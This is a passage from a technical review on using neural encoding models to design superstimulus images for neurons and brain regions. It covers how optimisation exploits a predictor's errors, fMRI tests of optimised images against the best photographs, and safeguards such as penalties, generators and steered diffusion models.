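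### How a less accurate model can still find superstimuli

In some of these experiments, the models found images that drove neurons harder than natural images did, even though the MIT model's accuracy fell sharply on those images and the models of Cowley and colleagues overestimated the responses to them. A model can find a better image without predicting its exact effect.

Let e(x) = p(x) − r(x) be the amount by which the model overestimates the response to image x, with both quantities in spikes per second. If n is the best photograph and x* the synthetic image, then

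r(x*) − r(n) = [p(x*) − p(n)] − [e(x*) − e(n)]

The left side is the real gain. The first bracket on the right is the predicted gain, and the second is how much more the model overestimates the synthetic image than the photograph. The real gain is positive as long as the second bracket is smaller than the first. Suppose a neuron fires 50 times a second for the best photograph, exactly as predicted. The model predicts 100 for the synthetic image, but the neuron fires 70 times. The image is still a superstimulus, because it drives the neuron 40% more than the photograph does, although the real gain is only 20 spikes a second instead of the predicted 50.

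For a designed image to drive a neuron, the model needs to be roughly right about which changes to an image raise the neuron's response, even if it is wrong about by how much. Cowley and colleagues tested this by altering photographs slightly, by about 4% of the brightness range on average, in whichever way the model predicted would raise or lower a neuron's response the most. People would hardly notice the difference, but the V4 neurons' responses changed considerably in the predicted directions. There are so many ways to alter a photograph by that amount that the models could hardly have found effective ones by luck.

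Experiments in mouse V1 provide similar evidence and also measure the shortfall. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) designed 20 images for each neuron. The images differed from one another as much as possible, but the predicted response to each was at least 85% of the predicted response to the neuron's most exciting input. They then showed the images to eight mice and recorded from 500 of the target neurons. As a control, they altered the most exciting input by the same overall amount in random directions, which produced much weaker responses. So the model had correctly identified which large changes a neuron would tolerate.

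The measured responses to the designed images averaged 75% of the response to the most exciting input, at least ten percentage points below the prediction. This shortfall is modest, but it doesn't include any overestimate of the response to the most exciting input, because the researchers compared the other responses with the measured response to that image. Natural images probably rarely produce such strong responses. When Ding and colleagues ran 41 million crops of photographs through the model, the predicted response reached the 85% level for only 0.006% of them.

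Some tests have found no drop in accuracy. In the V4 inception loops, the correlation between predicted and measured responses was 0.61 for both held-out photographs and the images made or chosen with the model. In the first inception loops, it was 0.68 for the most exciting inputs, and Ding and colleagues reported about 0.75. These are good results, but correlation doesn't show whether responses are as large as predicted. If a neuron fired exactly half as much as predicted for every image, the correlation would still be 1. The tests also mixed images designed for one neuron with images designed for others, so a model could score well by identifying which images were designed for which neuron. Working out how much of a predicted gain will appear requires the measured size of the response as well as the correlation.

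A model's accuracy on natural images doesn't show how well it can design images that control neurons. *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* compares two encoding models of macaque inferotemporal cortex. One used features from a standard object-recognition network, and the other from a version of that network trained to resist small, misleading changes to its input. The two models predicted the neurons' responses to natural images almost equally well. The researchers then used each model to design images meant to raise or lower a neuron's firing by set amounts, and the models differed greatly in how well their images controlled the neurons.

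## How optimisation finds a predictor's errors

A search guided only by predictions favours images that the model overrates, even if the model is right on average across all images.

### The best of a thousand candidates

Ordinary, unbiased error is enough to produce this effect. As before, let p be the predicted response to an image, r the brain's response and e the model's overestimate, so that p = r + e. Suppose that across a pool of candidate images, r and e are independent and follow normal distributions (bell curves) centred on zero, with standard deviations σr and σe. Among the images with a given prediction p, the average real response is then

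E[r | p] = p · σr² / (σr² + σe²)

When two quantities are jointly normal, the average of one changes linearly with the other, and the slope is their covariance divided by the variance of the second. The covariance of r and p is σr², because e is independent of r, and the variance of p is σr² + σe². The slope is therefore σr² / (σr² + σe²), which is the share of the variation in predictions that comes from real differences between images. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove the same result for models that score text.

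If we pick the candidate with the highest prediction out of 1,000, its prediction will be, on average, 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, as for the largest of 1,000 draws from any normal distribution. Let σr = 1. If σe = 0.5, the predictions have a standard deviation of √1.25, or about 1.12, so the chosen candidate's predicted response is about 3.6, and four fifths of that is real. If σe = 1.5, the standard deviation is about 1.80 and the predicted response is about 5.8, but less than a third of that is real.

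| σe | Correlation between p and r | Winner's predicted response | Winner's expected real response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| 1.5 | 0.55 | 5.8 | 1.8 |

The less accurate model predicts a higher brain response to its optimised image, but that image produces a weaker response. Anyone who compared the two models by their highest predictions would choose the less accurate one.

Smith and Winkler called this the optimizer's curse in 2006, according to *Valuing Winners* (2026). If we know σr and σe, we can correct the forecast by multiplying every prediction by the fraction above. The penalty on large weights in ridge regression has a similar effect. But the correction shrinks all the predictions in proportion, so the same image still has the highest prediction, and its expected real response is still 1.8.

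In this simple case, a larger pool still helps. The best of a million draws lies about 4.86 standard deviations above the mean, so with σe = 1.5 the winner's predicted response rises from 5.8 to 8.8 and its expected real response from 1.8 to 2.7. As Gao and colleagues point out, if this were the only effect, the real value would always rise with the predicted one. In their experiments the real value eventually fell, so there must have been another effect.

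Large errors may be more common than a normal distribution allows. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) examines the adage that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. It finds only a weak effect when the errors are normally distributed, but when they follow a power law, which makes extreme values much more common, pushing the measure higher can make the real outcome worse.

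Suppose the better model above has a defect that makes it predict a response of 10 for one image in 10,000, whatever the real response is. A search of 1,000 images has only about a 10% chance of including such an image, so the image it selects will usually have a real response of about 2.9. A search of 100,000 images will almost certainly include at least one defective prediction, and the expected real response to the image it selects will be zero, the same as for an image picked at random. A test on a few hundred held-out images would probably miss the defect.

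Errors may also depend on the response. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that the two are independent. If a model overestimates most for images that truly excite the neuron, error makes up a larger share of a high prediction than it would under independence, provided that errors vary less than responses. With σe = 0.5 and a correlation of 0.5 between r and e, the real response's share of the prediction falls from 80% to 71%.

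### Why following the gradient can be worse

Picking from a fixed pool limits how strange the chosen image is likely to be. The best of n random candidates is at most n times as likely as a single random draw to be any particular kind of image. If one photograph in a billion has a peculiarity that the model overrates, a search of 1,000 random photographs has at most a one-in-a-million chance of returning such an image. Gao and colleagues use the formula log n − (n − 1)/n to measure how far this kind of selection moves from the original distribution. It gives 5.9 for 1,000 candidates and only 10 for 60,000.

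A gradient search has no such limit. Each step starts from the image that the previous step produced, so after thousands of steps the search may reach an image that no camera would ever take. It also picks its direction using the model's errors. The gradient of the prediction is the sum of two slopes, ∇p = ∇r + ∇e, and a step along it climbs both. If the two slopes are perpendicular, the share of a small step's predicted gain that is real is

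|∇r|² / (|∇r|² + |∇e|²)

This looks like the earlier fraction, but with slopes in place of standard deviations. Held-out tests give an idea of σe, how much the error varies from one natural image to another. They don't measure |∇e|, how quickly the error changes as the pixels change, including in ways that natural images rarely vary. A model could have a small σe and still have an error slope three times as steep as the slope of the real response, in which case 90% of the predicted gain from each step would be error.

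McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) tested how sharply encoding models' predictions change when an image changes slightly, in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes*. They used 14 standard networks to build models of the human face, place and body areas. These models all predicted responses to held-out photographs about equally well. They then altered photographs in whichever direction changed the predicted response most, by an amount too small for people to notice in a pilot test. In one example, the alteration pushed the face area's predicted response to a face photograph far outside the expected range. When they shuffled the same alteration and added it to the photograph, the prediction barely changed.

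The shuffled version has so little effect because an image has so many pixels. A 256 × 256 colour image consists of almost 200,000 numbers, and a random change to all of them typically moves the prediction only about 1/440 as far as a change of the same size along the gradient. A model's predictions can therefore be stable under random noise even when a search can find small changes to the image that shift them a lot.

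Cowley and colleagues found that real V4 neurons react strongly to small, well-chosen changes in an image, so a model that predicts such reactions may be right. The disagreement between models is better evidence of error. An alteration that greatly changed one model's prediction often had little effect on the predictions of others that were just as accurate on unaltered photographs, so the models can't all be right about how the brain would respond. McNeal and Ratan Murty didn't scan anyone looking at the altered photographs, so we don't know which models were wrong.

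Engineers who design molecules or materials against a model fitted to existing data have the same problem. *Diversity By Design* (2025) notes that such models may overrate designs unlike their training data, and that ordinary optimisation methods often exploit this error. *Regulatory DNA sequence Design with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), however, reports that gradient search unexpectedly produced designs that a separate model scored highly, and suggests that the nature of the DNA data may be the reason. Gradient search can do worse than picking from a pool, but how much worse depends on the model and the data.

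### Which models of V4 hold up

The MIT researchers' V4 model was only about 54% accurate on the images designed from it, and their recordings also show which neurons and kinds of model were most affected. In *How well do models of visual cortex generalize*, Ren and Bashivan (2024) used these recordings to test encoding models based on 38 networks. They fitted each model to responses to 640 greyscale pictures, each showing an object such as a car or a face against a random photographic background, then tested it on held-out pictures of this kind and on the synthetic images.

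The model using ResNet50, a standard object-recognition network, predicted 85% of recording sites well (a correlation above 0.6) on the natural pictures, and no site fell below 0.4. On the synthetic images, it predicted only 38% of sites well, and 40% fell below 0.4. The model therefore still worked for many sites but largely failed for many others.

When Ren and Bashivan refitted the weights to the responses to synthetic images, the model predicted responses to other synthetic images better but barely predicted responses to natural pictures. The network's features could describe either set of responses, but weights learned from one set didn't work for the other.

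The 38% figure may be optimistic for images optimised against ResNet50. The MIT researchers had designed the synthetic images using a model based on a different network, AlexNet. The images were unusual for ResNet50, but the design process had not selected them for ResNet50's own errors, as optimising against it would.

The five models that did best on the synthetic images were all based on adversarially trained networks, which are trained to classify adversarial examples correctly. This training should make a network's outputs change less sharply when the image changes. McNeal and Ratan Murty found that encoding models built on such networks were much less sensitive to tiny alterations and similarly accurate on photographs. But among the 38 networks, resistance to adversarial attacks didn't predict accuracy on the synthetic images, and training with medium-sized changes worked better than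 training with very small or very large ones.

A network trained by Momentum Contrast, which learns from pictures without labels, also did well. Gifford and colleagues found the same in human brain scans. On natural scenes, this network predicted responses better than an ordinary ResNet50 in some visual areas and worse in others, but on artificial images it did better in both lower and higher areas. Because the two networks have the same architecture, the difference must come from how they were trained.

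Ren and Bashivan pooled the predictions of the five best layers from each of the five best networks, which improved accuracy on the synthetic images by only 1.6% over the best single model. Models with nearly identical scores often made very different predictions for individual images, so pooling could cancel some of their errors. But the models also tended to do badly on the same sites, and pooling can't remove errors they all share.

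Several scores that one might use to choose a model did not predict which models would generalise. A model's accuracy on the synthetic images was not significantly related to its accuracy at recognising objects, either in ordinary photographs or in four harder collections that included sketches, paintings and corrupted photographs. Networks trained on much more data, either 400 million captioned images or 3.5 billion Instagram pictures, predicted V4 responses less well than similar networks trained on about a million labelled photographs.

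### A predicted superstimulus for the face area

In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) used gradient search against TRIBE v2, the large encoding model of human fMRI responses, to design still images for seven brain regions, including the face area. TRIBE v2 expects video, so they presented each image as a clip of 64 identical frames. They adjusted the image's frequency components directly, without a generator, for 3,000 steps.

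The search maximised the average predicted response in the target region minus the average in the rest of the cortex, with a small penalty on strong frequency components. Without the subtraction, it tended to find images that raised predictions in many regions at once. The search ran from five random starting points for each region, and the reported result was the one with the highest predicted response in that region.

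| Image | Predicted response of the face area |
|---|---|
| Random noise (average of five images) | −0.020 |
| Line drawing of a face | 0.039 |
| Photograph of a face | 0.080 |
| Optimised image, greyscale | 0.339 |
| Optimised image, colour | 0.343 |

The predicted response to the optimised image was about four times that to the photograph. Bladon and Bent call this a super-stimulus effect, but they measured no brain responses, so the image is at most a predicted superstimulus.

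The evidence is weak even as support for a claim about the model's predictions, because they compared the image with only one photograph and one drawing. They say these comparisons give only a rough sense of scale. Ratan Murty and colleagues ran millions of photographs through their own model of the face area, and a similar search with TRIBE v2 might find some that score far above 0.080.

The score of 0.339 isn't unusually high for this model either. *Can a Neural Encoding Model Replicate an fMRI Visualization Study?* (Nasirzadeh Orang and While, 2026) reports that for an ordinary 52-second video with sound, the middle 95% of the model's predictions ran from about −0.35 to 0.54. These predictions aren't directly comparable with an average over the face area, but they suggest that the photograph may have scored low partly because it was silent, grey and motionless, and that a film of a moving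 face might score about as high as the optimised image.

Bladon and Bent also let the search use colour, and the results suggest that some of the score comes from the predictor's errors. Colour tripled the number of values the search could adjust but raised the predicted response by only 0.004. The colour image still contained a recognisable face, but with a pink and teal tint and a layer of fine texture over it. They think the texture raises the prediction by exploiting the video network that supplies TRIBE v2's features. If so, the two images get almost the same score for different reasons, which can't be seen from the score alone.

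In another test, the search started at low resolution and added finer detail later, so it had to settle the overall layout before it could use texture. The face area's predicted response was then 13.3 times the average for the other regions, compared with 3.6 times when the search started at full resolution.

The clearest face, with a well-defined eye, brow, nose and mouth, scored lower than some other images. So if v is how much an image looks like a face, the image with the highest p didn't have the highest v. Bladon and Bent recommend choosing representative images by eye instead of by score.

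### How much of the prediction might be real

At least part of the predicted gain may be real, because a model trained on about 450 hours of brain scans is unlikely to be completely wrong. There is some evidence for this in the images, which for most of the seven regions had features that those regions are known to prefer. Images for V1 contained small edges, those for V4 had larger curves, and those for the face area had eyes, noses and mouths. Images for MT, an area that responds to motion, contained streaks like those in a long-exposure photograph, even though the search could only make still images. Images for the place area were less convincing, with parallel lines that didn't look like scenes.

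TRIBE v2 can also get the direction of an effect right for artificial still images. Nasirzadeh Orang and While gave it pictures of two kinds of chart and compared its predictions with results from an earlier fMRI study. The model correctly predicted which kind of chart would produce more activity in 11 of 14 patches of cortex. Random guesses would do this well only about 3% of the time if the patches were independent, which they probably aren't. However, the researchers couldn't compare the sizes of the effects, which is the comparison needed to judge a claimed fourfold increase.

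There are also reasons to expect a large error. When d'Ascoli and colleagues tested TRIBE v2 on new people, its predictions correlated with the group's average response at only about 0.4 in the best dataset. Those tests used natural films, and a still image presented as video is further from the training data. Bladon and Bent call this set-up mildly out of distribution, while *Boosting Brain-to-Image Decoding with TRIBE v2 Data Augmentation* (2026), which also presents still images as video, calls it "significantly out-of-distribution".

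The predicted gain over the photograph is 0.339 − 0.080 = 0.259. If the model overestimates the optimised image by 0.1 more than it overestimates the photograph, the real gain is about 0.16, and the optimised image still drives the face area more than the photograph does. If the difference in overestimates is 0.3, the face area responds less to the optimised image than to the photograph. We can't find out how large the difference is by running TRIBE v2 again, because that only produces more values of p.

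To find out, researchers would need to scan people while they looked at the optimised image, the photograph and the noise, repeating each many times. They would locate each person's face area with a separate localizer scan and average over several people, because TRIBE v2 was predicting a group average. Scanner units depend on how the data are processed, so a ratio would be easier to compare than a raw difference. TRIBE v2 predicts a gain from photograph to optimised image about 2.6 times the gain from noise to photograph. A measured ratio close to 2.6 would support the prediction. A ratio of 0.5 would mean most of the predicted gain was error, and a negative ratio would mean the photograph drove the face area more than the optimised image did.

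The same session could include the photographs that TRIBE v2 scores highest in a large collection, since the optimised image is a superstimulus only if it drives the face area more than any of them does. It could also include images saved at different stages of the search. If measured responses rose at first and then levelled off while predictions kept climbing, researchers would know roughly when the search started to exploit the model's errors.

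Bladon and Bent suggest comparing their images with real fMRI data in future work. Researchers have already scanned people looking at images optimised against earlier models. Shinkle and Lescroart found that images optimised for the face area drove it more than images optimised for other regions did. Gu and colleagues scanned six people looking at optimised synthetic images and natural photographs chosen by a model.

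## Brain-scan tests of optimised images in people

Brain-scan tests of optimised images support different conclusions depending on the comparison images. If an optimised image activates its target region more than an average photograph does, the encoding model has learned something real about that region. If it activates the region more than images optimised for other regions do, its effect is specific. It counts as a superstimulus only if it activates the region more than the best photographs tested.

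### Synthetic images against the best photographs

Gu and colleagues made the most direct comparison with photographs. They used data from eight people who each viewed 9,000 to 10,000 natural scenes in a scanner, and fitted encoding models to each person's fusiform face area, extrastriate body area and visual word form area, which responds to written words. They then averaged the eight people's models so that they could optimise images for a typical brain.

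For each region, the researchers selected two sets of 40 from 72,000 photographs: those with the highest predicted responses and those with predicted responses closest to average. They made matching sets of synthetic images with NeuroGen, which connects an encoding model to the BigGAN-deep image generator. NeuroGen first generates 100 pictures of each of 1,000 kinds of object to find the kinds with the highest predicted responses. It then adjusts the rest of the generator's input to raise the predicted response further.

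Six new people viewed all 480 images. In all three target regions, the images meant to produce a high response produced more activity than the images meant to produce an average one. This was true of both photographs and synthetic images, so the group model worked on people whose data had not been used to fit it.

The synthetic images did not beat the best photographs in any of the three target regions. Gu and colleagues also looked at neighbouring regions with similar preferences, where the results were mixed:

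| Region measured | Region the images were for | Stronger response to |
|---|---|---|
| Fusiform face area | Same region | No significant difference |
| Extrastriate body area | Same region | No significant difference |
| Visual word form area | Same region | Photographs |
| Anterior temporal face area | Fusiform face area | Synthetic images |
| Fusiform body area | Extrastriate body area | Synthetic images |
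| Medial temporal face area | Fusiform face area | Photographs |
| Second visual word form area | Visual word form area | Photographs |

The two wins for synthetic images are weaker than they look, because in both regions the "best" photographs were the best for a different region and produced no significantly greater response than the average photographs. Photographs chosen for the anterior temporal face area itself might produce much stronger responses.

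The loss in the word area probably occurred because BigGAN-deep can't write legible text. NeuroGen produced images of things that usually carry text, such as speedometers, bottles and watches, but the marks on them were unreadable. The photographs included road signs that people could read.

Gu and colleagues also found a larger gain in people whose responses the model predicted more accurately. Gain here means the difference in response between the high and average sets, divided by the spread of the responses, not the advantage of synthetic images over photographs. Some correlation between accuracy and gain is expected, because the researchers calculated both from the same scans. A larger response to the high set than to the average set raises both numbers, and noise in a person's scans lowers both. The result fits the idea that better models give better control, but a proper test would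 measure accuracy on separate images.

### Models fitted to one person

The six participants' brains responded quite differently to the same pictures. The correlation between two people's responses in the same region ranged from 0 to 0.35. In a second session, Gu and colleagues therefore tried to model each person's face area separately. Each personal model was a weighted sum of the eight original models' predictions, and the weights were fitted to that person's responses to 384 images from the first session. Each participant then viewed images optimised or selected for their own brain, for the other participants and for the group.

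In the face area, the personalised synthetic images produced almost exactly the same response as the group ones (a difference of −0.002 on a normalised scale, p = 0.984). They produced slightly less activity than the personalised photographs, but this difference was not significant.

In three other face regions, which the search had not targeted, synthetic images made for the person viewing them produced more activity than those made for someone else. In the anterior temporal face area, the personalised synthetic images also produced more activity than the personalised photographs, with a difference of 0.103. Gu and colleagues count this as a replication of their first result.

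That comparison used a poor set of photographs, though. In this region the personalised photographs produced 0.136 less activity than the group photographs, so the personalised synthetic images produced about 0.03 less than the group photographs. By the same calculation, the group synthetic images produced about 0.155 less than the group photographs, which reverses the first session's result. This reversal may be due to chance, because the second session included only 12 images in each group set, but it makes the replication doubtful.

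### Tests of selectivity

Shinkle and Lescroart tested whether images made for one brain region excite it more than images made for other regions. They made images for five regions, including the face and body areas, an early visual area called V3 and a region that responds to scenes. With models fitted to individual participants, the images made for a region produced the strongest response there in four of the five regions, in both people whose results they report. The difference was significant in three regions for one person and only in the face area for the other.

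They then made images from the averaged predictions for four people and showed them to four others. The intended images produced significantly more activity in V3, the face area and the body area. The responses were about as large as in the first experiment, so using a group model seems to have made little difference.

This experiment didn't compare the synthetic images with photographs, so it can't show that they drove responses above natural levels. Before optimising, Shinkle and Lescroart standardised each region's regression weights and subtracted the average weights of all five regions, so an image could score highly by exciting the other regions less as well as by exciting its target more. Suppose an image made for the face area produces a response of 1.0 there, images made for other regions produce 0.4, and a good photograph of a face would produce 1.2. The image would easily pass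 the experiment's test, although the photograph would produce a larger response.

A larger experiment did include natural images, but its main comparison was also about selectivity. In *Generative modeling tools for characterizing human higher visual cortex*, Henderson, Luo and colleagues (2025) reported scans of people looking at images from BrainDiVE. This method uses an encoding model to guide a diffusion model, which turns noise into a picture step by step. *Diffusion-based stimulus optimization reveals functional organization across higher visual cortex* (2026), a later account, reports that the images produced significantly greater category selectivity than natural images in 12 new participants.

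Category selectivity usually compares a region's responses to its preferred category with its responses to others, so it can rise even if the region doesn't respond more strongly to anything. For example, the face area becomes more selective if its response to places falls from 0.4 to 0.2 while its response to faces stays at 1.0. The BrainDiVE researchers also found images that activated the fusiform face area and a nearby face region differently. Their result is good evidence that optimised images can separate regions more cleanly than natural ones, but it doesn't establish that the images were superstimuli.

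Gifford, Jastrzębowska and colleagues (2024), in *In silico discovery of representational relationships across visual cortex*, searched 73,000 natural photographs for ones that their encoding models predicted would excite one visual area and quieten another. The models predicted high responses in V1 and low responses in V4 to photographs full of fine detail, such as green vegetation, and the reverse for objects on plain backgrounds, such as a plane in the sky. They then confirmed their findings by scanning new people. They compared the chosen photographs with images selected without optimisation, so this study too tested whether images could control responses, not whether they could exceed the best natural response.

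### Images aimed at the amygdala

In *NeuroVolve*, Chen, Jamison and colleagues (2025) compared images optimised to drive the amygdala with both neutral photographs and the best photographs for that region. The amygdala is a small structure deep in the brain that is involved in emotion and isn't mainly visual.

NeuroVolve represents the content of a picture as a list of 12,288 numbers. An encoding model predicts the brain's response directly from these numbers, and NeuroVolve adjusts them to raise or lower the prediction. A diffusion model then turns the adjusted numbers into a picture. The picture may lose some of what made the prediction high, so the researchers scored the finished pictures with a second model, a validation encoder. For the amygdala, both models were averages over eight people.

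The researchers prepared five sets of 65 images. Three sets contained photographs chosen from 72,000 because their predicted amygdala responses were the highest, the lowest or the closest to zero (neutral). The researchers made the other two sets by optimising the neutral photographs to raise or lower the predicted response. Each search ran for 500 steps, but they took images from the earliest checkpoint at which the second model's average prediction had reached 95% of its largest change, because later images tended to look alike. For each starting photograph, they generated five images at that checkpoint and kept the one with the most extreme prediction.

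The upward search mostly produced faces with strong expressions, including smiles and open mouths with visible teeth. The downward search mostly produced buildings, vehicles and other outdoor structures, with no people. Seven new participants viewed all 325 images twice, and the researchers excluded one who had moved too much. For the remaining six, the average amygdala responses compared as follows:

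| Comparison | Higher average response | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Best photographs and neutral photographs | Best photographs | 0.00000005 |
| Images optimised upwards and neutral photographs | Optimised images | 0.000008 |
| Images optimised upwards and best photographs | No significant difference | 0.870 |
| Images optimised downwards and neutral photographs | No significant difference | 0.088 |

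The search turned neutral photographs into images that excited the amygdala more, as predicted, but these images didn't excite it more than the best photographs did. The p-value of 0.870 for that second comparison doesn't prove that the two sets were equally effective. The optimised images raised the amygdala's response by roughly five sixths as much as the best photographs did. We can estimate this ratio from the p-values because all the sets were the same size and the tests shared one estimate of noise.

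The main analysis averaged each image's responses across the six people before testing, so it didn't account for differences between people. When Chen and colleagues allowed for those differences, the optimised images still beat the neutral photographs, but the evidence was much weaker (p = 0.034).

As a side effect, V4 responded more to the optimised images than to the matching photographs, whether the search was raising or lowering the amygdala's response. Chen and colleagues suggest that the bright colours and textures of the generated pictures may be responsible. If so, part of the brain's response to an optimised image comes from the generator's style rather than the goal of the search.

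### A more optimistic forecast for visual areas

Chen and colleagues also ran NeuroVolve on six visual areas, including the face area and V1, for each of the eight people whose data they had used to build the models. They didn't scan anyone viewing these images. For each person and region, they optimised 1,000 images, used the second encoding model to pick the best 100, and compared these with the 100 photographs that the same model ranked highest. The optimised images had higher predicted responses for most people and regions, and were better examples of the categories these regions prefer. A separate image classifier labelled 85% of the images made for the face area as faces, against 60% of the photographs.

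However, Chen and colleagues warn that the comparison is not an independent test, because the second model both selected the images and scored them. Selection favours images that the model overrates, whether photographs or synthetic images, but the bias is probably stronger for synthetic images because the model learned only from photographs.

The amygdala result does not show that this forecast is wrong, because the two analyses differed in too many ways. The forecast used models of individual people instead of group averages, ran each search to its end and kept only the best tenth of the images. The amygdala experiment stopped each search early and kept one image from every starting photograph. The forecast also concerns areas that respond mainly to what people see, where encoding models tend to be more accurate. A brain scan might confirm the forecast, but for now these images are only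 predicted to be superstimuli.

### Why the results differ from those for single neurons

Researchers have made superstimuli for many single neurons in animals, but none of these scans shows synthetic images beating the best photographs for their target region. Part of the reason may be a larger search for photographs, as in Cowley and colleagues' V4 experiment. Gu and colleagues and Chen and colleagues each searched 72,000, whereas Ponce and colleagues used at most 2,550. The target regions may matter too. Faces, bodies and words are common in photographs, so there may be little room to improve on the best ones. Gu and colleagues suggest that synthetic images would have a bigger advantage for voxels that prefer something photographs rarely show, such as a zebra riding a bicycle.

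Averaging over many cells may also limit the gain. If a region contains N neurons and rᵢ(x) is the response of neuron i to image x, then

max (1/N) Σ rᵢ(x) ≤ (1/N) Σ max rᵢ(x)

The left side is the largest average response that any single image can produce. The right side is the average if each neuron could be shown the image that drives it most. Suppose the best photograph makes each of two neurons fire 50 times a second. A superstimulus for the first neuron might make it fire 70 times a second but the second only 30, so the average is still 50. Whether this happens in practice depends on how differently the neurons respond to the same images. The array experiments by Ponce and colleagues show that a search can increase the firing of many neurons at once. We can't determine from the scans how much averaging matters, because they don't measure the individual neurons in a voxel.

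Group-level encoding models are a less convincing explanation. They should weaken control over any individual's brain, but Gu and colleagues chose their photographs with the same group model, so this would have affected both kinds of image. Personalising the models also didn't help in the face area. That doesn't rule the explanation out, because each personal model could only reweight the predictions of eight other people's models, so it couldn't capture anything distinctive about a participant that all eight had missed. Chen and colleagues think models trained on much more data from one person might produce stronger effects.

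Using a generator that keeps images natural clearly affects the results in some cases, such as the illegible text in images optimised for the word area. The realism setting that Gu and colleagues chose may have ruled out stranger, more effective images, but it probably also protected the search from the encoding model's errors. Their group model predicted responses to synthetic images about as accurately as responses to photographs. But a study of 126 encoding models of the face, place and body areas, presented in Vision Sciences Society's *Functional Organization of Visual Pathways 2* (2026), reports that the models did not predict responses to synthetic stimuli. A freer generator might therefore find images that drive stronger brain responses, or images that produce strong responses only in the model's predictions. Shinkle and Lescroart's method had the most freedom, but their results can't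 show which happens because they had no photographs for comparison.

Early stopping can explain very little of the amygdala result. The researchers stopped each search when the second model's prediction had reached 95% of its largest change, so continuing would have added about 5% to the predicted gain. Stopping early could have reduced the real response by more than that only if the response was still rising when the prediction had nearly levelled off.

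Noise is a bigger problem, especially in the amygdala. In *Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks* (Jang and Kragel, 2025), encoding models fitted to brain scans of people watching a film predicted amygdala activity with an average correlation of only about 0.05, compared with 0.22 in early visual areas. Jang and Kragel also synthesised images for parts of the amygdala, but tested them only on the models. Such weak predictions provide little guidance for an image search, although Chen and colleagues used different models and more data per person.

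Noise in the scans could also hide a real advantage, since both comparisons with photographs involved only six people. But in the amygdala experiment, the optimised images did slightly worse on average than the best photographs. The same p-values give a rough 95% range for the optimised images' effect, from about half the best photographs' effect to about a sixth more than it. The experiment could therefore have missed a small advantage, but probably not a large one, at least in these six people.

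None of these experiments used the brain's responses to update the images during the scan. Gu and colleagues say this would be difficult and suggest that working offline may partly explain why their control was weaker. Working offline can't be the whole explanation, because the successful model-guided searches in mouse V1 and macaque V4 were also done offline.

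## Restricting the search and checking its results

Researchers who optimise images against an encoding model protect themselves from its errors in several ways. Some restrict which images the search can reach. Others check the finished images with another model, or show them to an animal or a person and refit the encoding model to the measured responses. Each safeguard works against particular errors, and most also reduce the real response that the images produce.

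### Penalties on fine texture

The simplest restriction is a penalty in the search's objective:

x* = argmax [p(x) − λR(x)]

R(x) is large for images the researchers consider implausible, and λ sets how heavily R(x) counts against the predicted response. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* uses such an objective to visualise what single voxels respond to.

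One common choice for R is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and is therefore highest for speckled images. A gradient search can often raise a prediction by adding fine speckle that the brain doesn't respond to. Blurring the gradient before each step also suppresses speckle. Pierzchlewicz, Willeke and colleagues (2023) did this in the baseline pixel search for *Energy Guided Diffusion for Generating Neurally Exciting Images*. Shinkle and Lescroart randomly altered the image during the search, so a pattern that worked only in one exact form did little to raise the prediction.

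A penalty suppresses texture that the neuron responds to as well as texture that only the model responds to. A heavy penalty would have removed the small edges from the images that Bladon and Bent made for V1. They chose by eye the smallest penalty weight λ that reduced the unwanted texture, and some suspicious texture still appeared in their colour images.

### Searching a generator's codes

A generator restricts the directions in which an image can change. When the search adjusts a code z instead of pixels, its gradient is

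∇p(G(z)) = Jᵀ∇p(x)

where the gradient on the left is with respect to z, and J records how much each pixel changes when each number in the code changes. XDREAM's generator makes 196,608 pixel values from 4,096 numbers. At any point, the search can therefore move the image in at most 4,096 independent directions, about 2% of the total.

Restricting the search to images that a generator can produce helps if the model's errors lie mostly in directions the generator can't produce. Suppose the slope of the model's error is three times as steep as the slope of the real response, so that only 10% of the predicted gain from a small step is real. If the error slope is spread evenly across all directions, the generator might remove 98% of its square but only half the square of the real slope. The real share of each step's gain would then rise from 10% to about 73%. The search would also climb more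 slowly, because it would lose some of the real slope.

Real errors are unlikely to be so evenly spread. If a model has wrongly learned that the face area responds to hats, because people in its training photographs often wore them, a realistic generator can still produce any number of images of hats. Engineers use realistic generators to look for mistakes like this. In *DiG-IN*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023) steer one with a classifier's output to investigate failures such as reliance on spurious features, or incidental details.

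Some generators also restrict the search much more than others. XDREAM's generator can approximate almost any picture. When Xiao and Kreiman scored images only by their distance from a target picture, the search found the target within 10,000 images. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* reports that BigGAN reconstructed random photographs much less faithfully, and tended to produce something like an object whatever the target was. This keeps a search close to ordinary photographs of objects, but it also explains why BigGAN did so badly in V1. NeuroGen uses BigGAN, so it has the same limitation. Luo, Wehbe and colleagues (2023), in *Brain Diffusion for Visual Exploration*, point out that BigGAN's categories mostly produce pictures of single objects.

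### Steering a diffusion model

Diffusion models can produce a wider range of scenes. They learn by predicting the noise in photographs that have had noise added to them. At noise level t, the noisy image is

xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · n

where x₀ is the clean photograph, n is random noise, and aₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the noise increases. To make a new picture, the diffusion model starts from pure noise, predicts the noise in it (ε), removes a little, and repeats. Researchers can steer this process by changing ε so that each step also raises the predicted brain response.

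One difficulty is that encoding models learn from clean photographs, so their predictions for noisy images are unreliable. Both of the methods described here therefore estimate the clean picture first:

x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − aₜ) · ε) / √aₜ

BrainDiVE, the method that Luo and colleagues introduced, then replaces ε with

ε′ = ε − γ√(1 − aₜ) · ∇p(x′ₜ)

where γ sets the strength of the steering. The encoding model scores x′ₜ, a mixture of x̂₀ and xₜ that consists mostly of x̂₀ while there is a lot of noise. Each step subtracts ε′ from the image, so subtracting the gradient from ε adds it to the image.

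Energy-guided diffusion, the method of Pierzchlewicz and colleagues, scores x̂₀ alone and scales the gradient to a length of 1:

ε′ = ε − λ · ∇p(x̂₀) / |∇p(x̂₀)|

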